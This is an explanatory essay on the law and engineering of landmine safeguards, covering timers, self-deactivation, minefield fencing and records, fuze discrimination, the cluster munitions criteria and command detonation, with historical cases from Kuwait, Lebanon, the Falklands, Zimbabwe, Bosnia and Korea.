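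The convention had little formal force. Navies without mines of the new pattern had to convert their stock only "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The rules apply only if every belligerent is a party, and Russia never signed. Bulgaria, which joined the First World War in 1915, had signed but not ratified, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, 1907). The delegates had also promised to reopen the question six months before the convention's first seven years ran out. The first ratifications came in November 1909, so they were due to do this in July 1916, in the middle of the war, but nobody kept the promise.

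In 1918 the American and British navies laid about 70,000 mines between Scotland and Norway, and their minesweepers spent much of the following year clearing them. In 1939 Germany began to lay magnetic mines, which need no contact with a ship, so they fell outside the convention, which covered "automatic contact mines". Britain treated Germany's unannounced minelaying that autumn as unlawful and retaliated by stopping German exports at sea. A legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 but has influenced customary law. The wars provide little evidence of whether the one-hour rule would have worked, because navies relied mainly on anchored mines.

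### From one hour to 120 days

An hour was probably long enough for drifting mines, which were mainly dropped in the path of a pursuing ship, but landmines often have to keep an enemy off a piece of ground for days or weeks. From the 1960s, aircraft and artillery could also scatter thousands of landmines, and usually nobody knew where each one fell.

States dealt with these remotely delivered mines in Protocol II (1980), the CCW's first set of rules on mines. An army could scatter mines only in an area that was a military objective or contained one, and it had to either record their location accurately or fit each mine with an "effective neutralizing mechanism". An automatic mechanism had to make the mine harmless or destroy it at the time the army expected its military purpose to end. A remotely controlled one would let somebody do this when the purpose actually ended.

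It makes sense for a mine to stay active only as long as it serves its purpose, but whoever sets an automatic mechanism has to guess in advance when that purpose will end, and no outsider can check the guess. The 1980 protocol set no limit on how long a mine could stay active or how often the mechanism could fail, and it did not require a mechanism if the army kept accurate records.

In 1996, Amended Protocol II set limits on how many mines may fail to disarm themselves. Armies may scatter anti-personnel mines only if the mines are designed and built so that no more than 10 per cent fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still functions as a mine 120 days after emplacement. Both limits apply only to activated mines. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard unless the army keeps them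 in a marked and guarded area. The protocol entered into force in December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations.

These are design standards, and the protocol provides no inspectors to count the mines left in the field. States could also delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they already had. During that time, their hand-laid anti-personnel mines had to at least self-deactivate, which suggests that the drafters trusted this backup more than the self-destruct timer.

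These numbers do not apply to anti-vehicle mines. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need only "to the extent feasible" a self-destruct or neutralizing mechanism and a backup, and hand-laid ones need neither. Under these provisions, the mine that the army engineer buried in the road to the depot could therefore lawfully stay live forever. CCW members tried for years to agree on stricter rules. In a 2006 report held by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the coordinator of the talks named "active life" as one of the two most contentious issues. He suggested making a limit optional or treating it as non-binding best practice, but the states did not reach consensus.

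### Why the backup is a battery

A self-destruct mechanism blows up the mine after a set time. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a study of the 1991 Gulf War by the US Congress's audit office, quotes an Army field manual on how the mechanism works in American scatterable mines. At launch the mine receives two arming signals, one usually physical, such as spin, and one electronic, which also starts the self-destruct clock. After a delay that lets the mine come to rest, it tests its own circuits, and about 0.5 per cent of mines fail the test and blow up immediately. The others stay active until something sets them off or they self-destruct. Most systems offer a choice of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The mines self-destruct after 80 to 100 per cent of the set time, so one set for four hours may go off after 3 hours and 12 minutes.

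For the mine to destroy itself, the battery must hold its charge, the clock must count, the circuit must deliver current, and the detonator must set off the main charge. If any of these steps fails, the mine stays on the ground.

Self-deactivation needs far less. Amended Protocol II defines it as automatically making a munition inoperable through the "irreversible exhaustion" of a component it needs, such as a battery. An electronic fuze cannot sense a target or fire without current, and a battery goes flat whether or not the clock works. The battery makes a good backup because the mine becomes safe sooner if the battery dies early, whereas a clock that stops early leaves the mine live. A permission for an AI agent that lapses unless someone renews it follows the same principle.

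This method doesn't suit every mine. A simple pressure mine with a striker and a spring has no battery to run down, so an army can't make its old stock safe by waiting. A battery may also last longer than its makers expected. Even when deactivation works, the casing, the explosive and the detonator are still there.

### The arithmetic of a thousand mines

Suppose an army scatters 1,000 mines that only just meet the 1996 standard. On day 30, up to 100 are still on the ground. By day 120 no more than one may still work, so the backup has to disable 99 of those 100. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can have a failure rate of up to 1 per cent, since 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001.

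But a single fault may affect both mechanisms. Suppose a faulty circuit in 10 of the 100 mines never starts the clock and draws so little current that the battery lasts beyond its 120 days, although the fuze can still fire. All 10 stay live, along with about one of the other 90, so 11 mines still work instead of one. A maker who tested the mechanisms separately would find failure rates of 10 per cent and about 2 per cent, multiply them, and expect two live mines. The maker could discover the other nine only by leaving complete mines out for 120 days and counting how many still work.

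Some shared faults are harmless. A battery that is flat from the start disables both the clock and the fuze, so the mine fails to destroy itself but can't hurt anyone who steps on it. Multiplying the two rates can therefore make a mine look better or worse than it is.

A mine-day is one working mine on the ground for one day. The table compares the most mine-days that the standard allows for 1,000 timed mines over ten years with the total for 1,000 persistent mines over the same period, if nobody clears any and none explodes or decays.

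| Period | Timed mines | Persistent mines |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Day 30 to day 120 | 100 × 90 = 9,000 | 90,000 |
| Day 120 to the end of year ten | 1 × 3,530 = 3,530 | 3,530,000 |
| Total | 42,530 | 3,650,000 |

The persistent mines produce about 86 times as much exposure as the timed mines. The difference in harm is probably larger, because almost 97 per cent of the persistent mines' mine-days come after the fourth month, when civilians are more likely to have returned. The shared fault raises the timed mines' total only to about 78,000 mine-days, though all of the increase comes after the fourth month.

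With a shorter timer, most of the exposure comes from mines that fail to self-destruct. At a four-hour setting, 1,000 mines that work properly add at most 167 mine-days. The field manual that GAO quotes also gives a failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent. If 50 mines in 1,000 failed and stayed live until their batteries died on day 120, they would add 6,000 mine-days. A more reliable self-destruct mechanism would therefore help the villagers much more than cutting the setting from four hours to two.

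A timer also limits how outdated the engineer's information can get while the mine is active. With the invented one-in-a-hundred weekly chance that the road reopens, his picture of it has about a 96 per cent chance of still being right on day 30, against 7 per cent after five years. But for those first 30 days, the timed mine is no better than a persistent one at telling a bus from a tank. If the checkpoint closes on day 10 and a bus comes on day 12, the timer does not protect the passengers.

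### Why dead mines still close the land

On day 121, the field may contain 99 dead mines and one live one that look the same. A field of 1,000 mines that only just meets the standard has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one live mine (1 minus 0.999 to the power of 1,000). A farmer who steps on one of the leftover mines will survive 99 times in 100, which is a large improvement on a persistent mine. But he can't know that the field is safe, and a bank or an aid agency is unlikely to treat it as safe.

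Deminers cannot rely on the odds either. The Moscow Times' *US cites changing Russian tactics as reason for reversing landmine policy* (2024) reports that Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch told AFP that deminers have to approach any explosive object knowing that it may explode, and that self-deactivation is "not enough". GAO found similar caution in the US military. An ordnance expert told its staff that disposal teams should leave Gators, which are American air-dropped mines, alone for 22 days, one and a half times the longest timer setting, and then normally blow up any they find remotely. In one American test, an anti-tank mine did not explode when it should have but went off when someone picked it up and shook it.

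So the benefit for clearance is much smaller than a factor of 86, because a clearance team still has to search the whole area even though at most a tenth of the mines are left to destroy. The best result for the land is for a mine to actually blow itself up.

### Kuwait

The United States has made some of the strongest claims for timed mines, and its audit office, GAO, has published some of the best evidence against those claims. According to GAO, the Pentagon said that self-destruction was 99.99 per cent reliable and self-deactivation more than 99.999 per cent reliable. The Pentagon's mine programme office said that tests of almost 67,000 timed mines at a proving ground over 14 years had left no live mines.

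No failures in 67,000 tries is much better than the protocol requires, but it can only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 22,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Multiplying the Pentagon's two figures as if the mechanisms were independent gives one live mine in a billion, which no test of that size could confirm. In The Washington Times (2020), Pentagon officials gave a chance of 6 in a million that an anti-personnel mine would still be active after its set period. That is 6,000 times as high, so they evidently didn't get it by multiplying the earlier figures.

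US forces reported using about 118,000 timed mines in the Gulf War, nearly all of them Gators. At the claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about 12 would have failed to self-destruct. Kuwait's government then paid an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems, to clear one of the country's seven battlefield sectors. The company reported finding 1,977 American mines there.

The Department of Defense objected that GAO's draft was assertion and speculation, and questioned whether the contractor had identified the mines correctly. That doubt has some basis, because the contractor counted 746 RAAMs, a type of anti-tank mine fired by artillery, while the services had reported firing only 432 in the whole war. Either the contractor misidentified some, or the military's records are incomplete. But even without the RAAMs, 1,231 mines remain, about a hundred times the expected number. The department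 gave GAO no count of its own, and its programme manager had visited the clearance work and judged it thorough and accurate.

The 1,977 mines come to about 1.7 per cent of those used, and the real failure rate was presumably higher, since the count covers only one sector. That is far worse than the Pentagon's 0.01 per cent, but slightly below the 2 to 5 per cent in the Army's field manual and well within the 10 per cent limit that states agreed on in 1996. The Kuwait count therefore discredits the Pentagon's figure but doesn't show that the mines would have broken the treaty standard.

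The count is also weak evidence about the batteries, because it doesn't show how many of the mines could still have gone off under a foot. The clearance teams treated all of them as dangerous, and some members believed they had seen Gators explode without any trigger more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the heat. Later tests suggest that many failed mines can no longer explode. In a test of another system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed in some way, but the testers classed only one as a dud that could still explode. However, an Army study in July 2000 put the dud rate of RAAMs at over 7 per cent with short timers and over 10 per cent with long ones. GAO adds that all American mines since 1970 have used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design, so a weakness in it could affect every type.

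### The M85

The record of the M85, an Israeli bomblet, shows more clearly how a shared fault arises. An artillery shell releases 49 of them over the target. Each should explode on landing, and if it doesn't, a burning fuse should set it off 15 seconds after it armed. The M85 provides evidence only about self-destruction, because it isn't a mine and has no battery to run down. King, Dullum and Østern (2007) studied it in *M85* for Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines. Many governments then regarded it as the best bomblet of its kind, and some wanted to exempt such bomblets from the coming ban on cluster munitions.

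In 2006 Norway test-fired 9,408 M85 bomblets onto flat, hard gravel, and only 104 of them, or 1.11 per cent, failed to explode. But the ground suited the impact fuze so well that few bomblets relied on their self-destruct device. The device caused 26 explosions and failed in nine bomblets that had armed but not exploded on landing. The trial therefore tested only 35 self-destruct devices, and about one in four of them failed. The devices made little difference to the overall failure rate, which would have been 1.38 per cent without them.

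The other 95 duds had never armed. The M85's backup, a burning fuse, can work only if a long arming sequence finishes, and it fires the same detonator as the impact fuze. A bent pin or a torn ribbon early in the sequence disables both. The impact fuze had failed to explode 130 bomblets in all, and in 95 of them, nearly three-quarters, the backup could not work.

Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon in the 2006 war. King and colleagues examined six sites, and at three of them they could work out how many bomblets had fallen from the shell parts on the ground:

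- 19 duds from at most 196 bomblets, a failure rate of at least 9.6 per cent;
- 17 duds from 147 bomblets, or 11.5 per cent;
- 6 duds from 49 bomblets, or 12.2 per cent.

This is roughly ten times the Norwegian rate, and the ground was mostly stony or hard. About half of the duds from shells that had opened normally were fully armed, which means both the impact fuze and the self-destruct device had failed.

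Three sites are a small sample, and they weren't chosen at random. They came from clearance groups' lists of places where people had found duds, so a place where every bomblet exploded would not have been included. That might explain three or four duds at a site, but it can hardly explain 17 where the test rate predicts fewer than two. The researchers also left out 43 duds from three shells that had opened too low or not at all, which makes their figures more conservative. Another clearance group had estimated only 1.5 to 3 per cent at a different site, though it recommended a fuller search there. King and colleagues don't offer 10 per cent as an average for Lebanon, and it shouldn't be used as one, but the evidence is good enough to reject 1 per cent as an upper limit on the failure rate in war.

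The owners of two of the three sites had been unable to use their land since the fighting. In April 2007 a woman in the village of Aynata was killed when she disturbed a buried M85 while working in her garden. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* reaffirms the study and adds that even a 1 per cent failure rate for all the cluster munitions used in Lebanon would have left about 40,000 duds.

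A mine with an electronic clock may well do better than a bomblet that has to arm while it spins through the air, though mines fired from a gun suffer some of the same stresses. It matters more that the Norwegian test, though large and honestly run, failed to predict the result in Lebanon because it gave very little information about the part that was supposed to protect civilians.

### American policy and the military case

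Since 1996 the United States has treated persistent and timed mines almost as different weapons. That year President Clinton gave up persistent anti-personnel mines, except in Korea and for training, but kept timed ones. A year later, other states refused to exempt those from the Mine Ban Treaty. In 2004 the Bush administration decided to stop using all persistent mines, including anti-vehicle mines, after 2010.

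US policy on timed anti-personnel mines has changed with almost every president since. In June 2014 the Obama administration ended their production and acquisition, Just Security reported at the time. The policy also banned their use anywhere except Korea, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*. The first Trump administration allowed them worldwide again in January 2020. The Department of Defense said then that the mines' safeguards would prevent them from threatening civilians after a conflict. That was an overstatement, because the mines can fail to self-destruct and they keep land out of use even when they no longer work. President Biden restored the near-global ban in June 2022.

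President Biden made an exception for Ukraine in November 2024. A $275 million arms package included non-persistent anti-personnel mines, and a second transfer followed in December. According to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, this ended a 32-year pause in American exports of such mines. US officials said Russia had changed tactics and was now sending infantry on foot ahead of armoured vehicles. Ukraine is a party to the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids anti-personnel mines with or without a timer. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that it is unclear whether the Trump administration continued the transfers.

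On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, rescinded the Biden policy in a memorandum that the Washington Post made public. The Post's story, carried by the Daily Herald as *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*, also reported warnings from ordnance experts that non-persistent mines often fail. The memorandum (Department of War, 2025) ends the general ban on anti-personnel mines but keeps the ban on persistent ones. It requires every mine, whether scattered or laid by hand, to self-destruct within 30 days and have a self-deactivating backup. This is stricter than Amended Protocol II because it covers hand-laid anti-vehicle mines, so the policy forbids an American engineer to bury the persistent mine in the road. But the memorandum also removes all geographic limits and lets regional commanders authorise use.

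Hegseth ordered a review within 90 days, and his interim rules apply until he signs a new policy. According to FCNL's 2026 guide *Understanding Landmines*, the United States has no ban on using anti-personnel mines. The guide also covers reports that US forces scattered timed anti-tank mines near Shiraz, Iran, in March 2026, which would be the first major American use since 1991.

The memorandum makes a reasonable military case for mines. They slow an attacker, steer him to where other weapons can hit him, and protect a small force from a larger one, while requiring fewer soldiers and less ammunition. A timer adds another advantage. GAO found that some American commanders in 1991 were reluctant to use mines where their own troops might have to pass. A timer that reliably clears the minefield after 48 hours lets them block a road and still use it themselves a few days later.

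It is hard to say how well this works in battle. GAO received no evidence that American mines caused any enemy losses or restricted enemy movement in the Gulf War. But the services kept poor records, and a tank column that turns back because of a minefield may not be recorded at all.

Whether timed mines are better for civilians depends on what the army would otherwise have done. They are far better than persistent mines, but if the army would otherwise have laid none, every mine-day is added exposure, including the first 30,000 in the table. Timers might also encourage armies to lay more mines. An army would have to lay about 86 times as many timed mines as persistent ones to produce the same exposure over ten years. But at the failure rate the protocol allows, ten times as many would leave as many objects in the ground to clear as the persistent mines would.

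A timer helps an army move through its own minefields only if someone tells the troops how it was set. During the 1991 ground offensive, American units drove through Gator minefields that nobody had told them about. The Air Force had flown more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, so the drivers could not know whether the mines around them had four hours left or 15 days.

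## Can fences, maps and narrower triggers take the person's place?

A timer does not protect someone who reaches a mine while it is still live. According to Article 36's *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012), an army can protect that person in only two ways, by keeping civilians away from the weapon or by using a trigger that does not respond to them. Both are meant to keep the situation around the mine as the commander assumed it would be. The checkpoint on the road to the depot did this only while soldiers stood there.

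### The duties that come with a minefield

Article 5 of Amended Protocol II (1996) covers hand-laid anti-personnel mines. An army may use persistent ones only inside a marked perimeter that military personnel monitor, with a fence or other barrier that effectively excludes civilians. The marking must be visible to anyone about to cross the perimeter. Before the army abandons the area, it must clear the mines or hand the area to another state's forces that accept responsibility for maintaining these protections and later clearing the mines.

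These duties keep somebody responsible for the minefield. An officer who sends a patrol to check the fence could send a clearance team instead, so each patrol involves a new decision to leave the mines in place. The time between the last human decision and a detonation therefore need not be much longer than the gap between patrols. For Claymore-type mines on tripwires, Article 5 waives the fence for up to 72 hours if the unit that set them up is right next to them and soldiers watch the area. The drafters evidently thought that soldiers nearby could replace a fence for that long.

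An army that loses the area to an enemy attack is excused from these duties until it regains control. An exception like this was probably unavoidable, because nobody can mend a fence under fire. But armies lay mines where they expect an attack, so this is a likely way for a minefield to change hands. The force that takes the area must then maintain or set up the protections "to the maximum extent feasible", but it may not know where the mines are.

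Article 9 requires every party to record its minefields and keep the records. For hand-laid mines, the records must fix the area from at least two reference points and give the number and type of mines, the date and time of laying, their lifetime and any anti-handling devices. Whenever feasible, they must also show the exact location of each mine or row of mines. For scattered mines, an estimated area is enough. But the army that laid the mines has to share its records with the other side only after active hostilities end, and it may withhold them for longer while either side's troops are on the other's territory. Until then, a force that captures mined ground can be required to fence the minefield without having any right to see the records.

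Article 5 does not apply to anti-vehicle mines, so the engineer must record his mine in the road but does not have to fence it. The protocol's general rule on precautions mentions fencing only as a possible measure. Once active hostilities end, whoever controls the road must clear the mine or keep civilians safe from it, and the army that left must provide technical and material help.

### Thirty-eight years behind wire

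Argentina told the United Nations that its forces had taken about 20,000 anti-personnel and 5,000 anti-vehicle mines to the Falkland Islands in 1982. After the war, the British military removed about 1,855 mines from the ground with Argentine help, but stopped because of injuries. The Monitor's *United Kingdom*, a country profile by a group that tracks landmine use and casualties, lists six military personnel injured in 1982 and two more in 1983.

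The *UK Declaration of Completion of implementation of Article 5*, addressed to the other members of the Mine Ban Treaty, describes how Britain put stock-proof fences and signs around the remaining minefields on the Falkland Islands, eventually listed as 122 areas. A bomb-disposal detachment based on the islands inspected them regularly and destroyed dangerous mines that had come to the surface. From 1989 it was a crime to enter a minefield, cut its fence, damage a sign or drive an animal in. Contractors began full clearance in 2009 and finished in November 2020. They destroyed 11,621 mines with no injuries, at a cost of £44 million.

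Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2021* (2021) cites British reports that mines have never killed or injured a civilian on the islands. The 11,621 mines lay in the ground for 27 years before the contractors started. If all of them still worked, that comes to about 115 million mine-days, more than 30 times the total for 1,000 persistent mines over ten years. Mine-days are a poor measure of danger where people can't reach the mines.

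Maps were of limited help. Britain had no Argentine records for 40 sites outside the capital, Stanley. Soldiers had drawn up many of the other records before they laid the mines, and some records disappeared soon after the war. The British therefore also fenced land where islanders' accounts or animal deaths suggested there were mines. They could fence this widely because the islands have only a few thousand inhabitants and the suspect areas came to about 13 square kilometres.

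The Falklands are a rather easy test of fencing. Britain told the treaty's members in 2008 that the mines' social and economic impact was negligible, and even a poor fence may be enough where few people need the land. The fences also had support that few minefields have: a garrison and a budget for almost four decades, and a criminal law from 1989.

### Who takes the fence

The deminers who cleared the Falklands came from Zimbabwe, which has a much larger mine problem of its own. In the 1970s the army of Rhodesia, as the country was then called, laid some 2.5 million anti-personnel mines along the borders with Zambia and Mozambique to keep guerrillas out. *A Historical Study of Land-Mines in Zimbabwe, 1963-1995* (Rupiah, 1995) describes a barrier with much of what Article 5 would later require, including game fences on both sides and an electronic alarm. The government also emptied the land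 around it. By late 1977 more than 580,000 people from the areas chosen for minefields were living in guarded villages, and soldiers were to shoot anyone they found in the forbidden zones.

This system began to fail before the war ended. The alarm produced so many false alerts that from 1975 the army cut back its responses, and a review recommended building later minefields without an alarm. In 1978 a political agreement began to open the guarded villages, but the army kept laying mines until November 1979.

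Zimbabwe's minefield records outlasted much of its fencing. *Zimbabwe* (2006), a country profile in the Journal of Mine Action, reports that the Rhodesian army handed its records to the new national army in 1980. By 1995 local people had stolen or destroyed nearly all the fencing along the longest stretch, 359 kilometres in the north-east. Farther south, the fence along one minefield was still up where it crossed commercial farms, but in the communal lands people had taken it for gardens and cattle pens. Near the Mozambican border post at Malvernia, national park staff had kept their section in good condition, but the barrier beyond the park was gone.

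The same army had laid these minefields in the same war, so the difference probably came from who lived beside them. A rancher or park ranger wants a fence there anyway, but a family short of land can put the wire to better use. Some villagers drove cattle through the minefields to open up ground for settlement. Rupiah thought replacing the fence in the north-east would be futile.

He reports at least 66 people killed and 402 maimed since independence, many of them newcomers who had never heard of the minefields. The figures come from a survey by a mine-clearance company, which had a commercial interest in the problem but warned that the figures might be as much as 40 per cent too low. HALO, a charity that clears mines there, now puts the number of people killed or injured at over 1,500. About 12 square kilometres were still mined at the end of 2024, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing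 the Mines 2025* (2025).

How often somebody inspects a fence matters more than how strong it is at first. Suppose, for illustration, that a fence develops ten gaps a year. If a patrol finds and mends them every month, each gap stays open for about two weeks on average, and the fence usually has none. With one inspection a year, it has five on average. If nobody comes, it has 50 after five years, and a fence twice as strong, developing five gaps a year, would still have 25. The Falklands and the Zimbabwean farms had somebody to mend their fences, but the communal lands did not.

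### Mines that move

Even a well-kept fence protects people only if the mines stay where they are. In May 2014 Bosnia had its worst floods in 120 years. The country's mine action centre, BHMAC (2014), announced that a river had carried off warning signs at Olovo and that mines had appeared in a landslide near Bosanska Krupa. Its director cited reports that landslides had moved "whole minefields and markings" (Reuters, via RTÉ). *Impact of Flooding on Mine Action in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Bajic, Ivelja and colleagues, 2015) gives early projections that the disaster directly hit 37 square kilometres of minefields and made another 80 square kilometres potentially dangerous.

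Mines might have moved into those 80 square kilometres, but they probably did not go far. Norwegian People's Aid (NPA), which was clearing mines in Bosnia at the time, said that mines seldom move more than a few metres unless they lie on a riverbank. It considered replacing lost signs more important than looking for displaced mines. Floods also covered suspect land in Croatia and Serbia, where Bajic and colleagues report no evidence of mines in new places. But a mine that moves a few metres can end up past a fence or outside its mapped row. Deminers who can't rule this out have to search the extra ground, even if hardly any mines have moved.

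Korea has a worse version of the problem, because some North Korean mines have wooden cases and float. In 2010 two men fishing near the border found two of them in a river. One blew up as they carried them home, killing one man and badly wounding the other, according to Fox News' *Land mines wash up on SKorean shores*. The Korea Times (2012) reported more such boxes drifting near the sea border. *South Korea recovers landmines believed to have washed from North* (Blackburn, 2026) reported in August that officials had found 15 suspected North Korean mines along the coast of one island county, where about 300 people dig for clams by hand.

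Kim reported in *Two North Korean Wooden Box Mines Found in Yeonpyeongdo and Inje* that of 19 mines South Korean soldiers collected after heavy rain in August 2020, 17 were their own army's and the two North Korean ones were empty wooden boxes. Both armies have guarded the border since 1953, so there are people to watch the minefields. But a fence that keeps people out won't stop a box mine from floating away, and the authorities downstream can do little except warn residents and search the shore.

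Marking one area also suggests that the ground outside it is safe. In October 2014 a mine killed two South Korean forestry workers and injured six others outside a marked minefield, according to The Monitor's *Korea, Republic of*.

### What a fuze can tell apart

A trigger that never responded to civilians would make the fence unnecessary. Anti-vehicle mines partly achieve this, since a person walking does not set off most of them. In 2001 the ICRC invited government experts to Geneva to work out how far this is true. The resulting *Report on the Technical Expert Meeting on anti-vehicle mines with sensitive fuses* (2001) goes through the fuzes by type, and the table gives some of its findings.

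| Fuze | What sets it off | Who or what else can do so |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure plate | A load, in some models only 10 to 50 kg | A person, on the sensitive models |
| Tripwire | A pull of 1 to 4 kg | Almost anyone |
| Tilt rod | A push of 1.5 to 21 kg on a thin mast | A person who brushes against it |
| Magnetic | A large amount of metal close by | A civilian car or a tractor |
| Two or three sensors together | A combination such as sound and magnetism | Rarely a person, but possibly a civilian vehicle |

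Some of the experts wanted pressure fuzes to require at least 150 kilograms to set them off. Canada agreed and, according to an ICRC compilation (2006), regards tilt-rod mines as anti-personnel mines that the Mine Ban Treaty forbids.

A running person can set off a mine even if its trigger requires a minimum of 150 kilograms. GICHD's *Mines other than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2012), a briefing by a Geneva centre that advises on mine clearance, cites Loughborough University measurements showing that a running man can press on the ground with a force equivalent to 213 kilograms. A boy of eight who weighs 30 kilograms can reach 146 when he runs downhill. The experts in Geneva had put the lightest military target, a dispatch rider on a motorcycle, at 175 to 225 kilograms. Because this range includes the force of a running man, no weight threshold can reliably distinguish the two.

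Designers can better exclude people by making the fuze respond to the shape of the load as well as its weight. One existing mine needs 150 to 200 kilograms spread over a 300-millimetre section, which a foot is unlikely to provide. Makers have their own reason to do this, since an expensive anti-tank mine is wasted if someone walking past sets it off.

That incentive is much weaker for civilian vehicles. An army's supply lorry is a lawful target, and a civilian lorry of the same model has the same weight, metal, heat and engine noise. Article 36 calls weight "a very poor proxy for military status", and better sensors only partly solve this, because a lorry's military status depends on its use. Proposals to confine AI weapons to military objects have the same problem.

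A fuze's target profile stays the same when the traffic over the mine changes. In north-west Cambodia, farmers had safely walked and worked for years on land that still held deeply buried anti-vehicle mines. When they became more prosperous, they bought tractors, which set off the mines, sometimes with ten or more people on board. Neither the mines nor their location had changed, and the people who laid them could hardly have foreseen the tractors. GICHD reports that a doubling of casualties from anti-vehicle mines cancelled out the country's progress against anti-personnel mines. SIPRI (2014) found that in some countries anti-vehicle mines had become the greater threat to civilians.

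### Mines that react to touch

An anti-handling device undoes much of what a high weight threshold achieves. The device, often a mercury switch or an electronic sensor, fires the mine when somebody moves it or tilts it by more than 20 to 40 degrees. A mine that needs 180 kilograms on its plate may therefore explode when a farmer hits it with a hoe. Armies fit these devices to stop the enemy from lifting mines and to slow him down, since he has to treat every mine as if it had one.

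The experts in Geneva could not suggest a design that would avoid this. Several thought it would be technically difficult to distinguish an accidental knock from an attempt to clear the mine, and a less sensitive device would no longer serve its military purpose. The risk is highest with scattered mines, which lie on the surface under grass or debris. One expert doubted that armies still needed the devices on buried mines in planned minefields, because soldiers should be watching those minefields anyway and could use sensors to detect an intruder.

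Amended Protocol II forbids anti-handling devices that can still work after the mine has deactivated. It also bans mines that a common metal detector can set off. Without these rules, such devices would make clearing the field, the last step of every fencing scheme, the most dangerous one. But the first rule does not cover anti-handling devices on persistent mines, because those mines never deactivate.

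CCW members tried to deal with these problems in an expert group that met from 2001 to 2006. Besides a limit on active life, they discussed fencing, records, sensitive fuzes and whether metal detectors should be able to find every mine. According to Article 36, governments could not agree on how much harm anti-vehicle mines did, how useful some types were in war, or what the proposed rules would achieve. The draft protocol therefore failed. Some states declared in 2006 that they would follow its practices as national policy, but their declarations did not bind other states. The ICRC (2012) wrote that the problem had "not been adequately addressed", and GICHD (2016) still found no specific international action.

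Article 36 considered even the stronger proposals inadequate because they would have required fences around some minefields and left others open to civilian traffic. It argued that if the fuze cannot recognise a civilian vehicle, no civilian can be allowed into any minefield. Article 36 is right about the fuze, but such a rule would in effect ban anti-vehicle mines from most roads, where armies want to use them.

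### Five tests at once

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions took a different approach and combined several limits. It bans weapons that scatter small bomblets, but Article 2(2)(c) leaves a munition outside the ban if it has all five of these features:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
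- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

According to the article, the list is meant to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". No single criterion covers both dangers. An exemption for any weapon with a self-destruct device or a low failure rate in tests might have kept the M85 legal. The table compares the M85 with two weapons that search for vehicles as they fall.

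| Test | M85 shell | American CBU-105 bomb | German SMArt 155 shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten | No, 49 | No, 40 warheads | Yes, 2 |
| Over four kilograms each | No | No | Yes |
| Detects a single target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-destruction | No, a burning fuse | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic self-deactivation | No | Yes | Yes |

The tests also make up for each other's weaknesses. If one in ten submunitions fails, a single shell of M85 bomblets leaves about five duds, while five shells with two submunitions each leave about one dud in total. The limit on numbers therefore protects civilians even if the makers have overstated how reliable the electronics are. The minimum weight makes it harder to pack many small bomblets into one shell, and it leaves room for a sensor and a battery. With target detection, a submunition that finds nothing should destroy itself instead of exploding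 wherever it lands, and if self-destruction fails, its battery should run down.

Inspectors can count and weigh submunitions, and none of the five tests depends on a failure rate measured at a proving ground. That avoids the trouble the M85 trials caused, but it also lets a submunition with poor electronics pass. Human Rights Watch found unexploded CBU-105 warheads in Yemen in 2015, despite their electronic safeguards.

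The third test protects civilians least, because a bus is also a single target object. Article 36 complained in 2012 that nobody had made clear how readily the heat of a civilian vehicle would set off SMArt 155 or similar weapons. The danger is limited mainly because these submunitions search a small patch of ground for only seconds, so the gunner's information about the traffic is usually minutes old. An anti-vehicle mine with an equally good sensor could stay active for years, and the convention does not apply to mines.

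## What is gained by keeping a person at the trigger?

A mine with a timer, a fence or a better fuze can still explode without anyone checking who is there. The alternative is command detonation, in which a soldier keeps watch and fires the charge. If the soldier walks away, the charge does not explode, whereas a victim-activated mine stays dangerous when left unattended.

### One munition, two triggers

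A soldier normally fires a Claymore from cover, using a hand-held device wired to the mine. The mine sends steel balls across a 60-degree arc, usually for 40 to 60 metres, although Human Rights Watch's *Development and Production of New Landmines* cites US Army tests that found a hazard out to 300 metres. The soldier can wait until he sees who is coming and can then decide whether to fire. If he uses the forbidden tripwire instead, the last human decision comes when he leaves, rather than seconds before the explosion.

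Makers design many of these mines to be set off either by command or by tripwire, and often pack both triggers in the same box, according to Human Rights Watch's *Claymore-Type and OZM-72 Command-Detonated Mines* (2006). A government can therefore own the mines lawfully while its soldiers carry everything they need to use them unlawfully. Human Rights Watch (2007) told a treaty meeting that officials running the treaty's committees had urged members to remove the tripwire parts permanently, instruct their forces and report voluntarily that they had done so. The United States, which never joined the treaty, relied on an order, which soldiers under attack can ignore more easily than they can replace a missing fuze. Landmine Monitor's country profile *United States* (2013) notes that American doctrine had long forbidden tripwires on Claymores everywhere except Korea.

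### Mines on a cable

Harbour garrisons used command detonation long before the Claymore existed. From the nineteenth century, they laid mines across the entrance and ran electric cables to a control post on shore. The crew at the post kept the mines switched off while friendly ships passed, and fired them when an enemy came. In October 1918 the German submarine UB-116 tried to enter Scapa Flow, the British fleet's anchorage in Orkney. Listening equipment on the seabed picked up its engines, and the crew on shore detonated the mines around it, killing everyone on board.

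The 1907 Hague rules covered only automatic contact mines, so they did not restrict these controlled minefields. But American harbour crews could also switch their mines to explode when a ship struck them, which made the minefield automatic until somebody switched it back.

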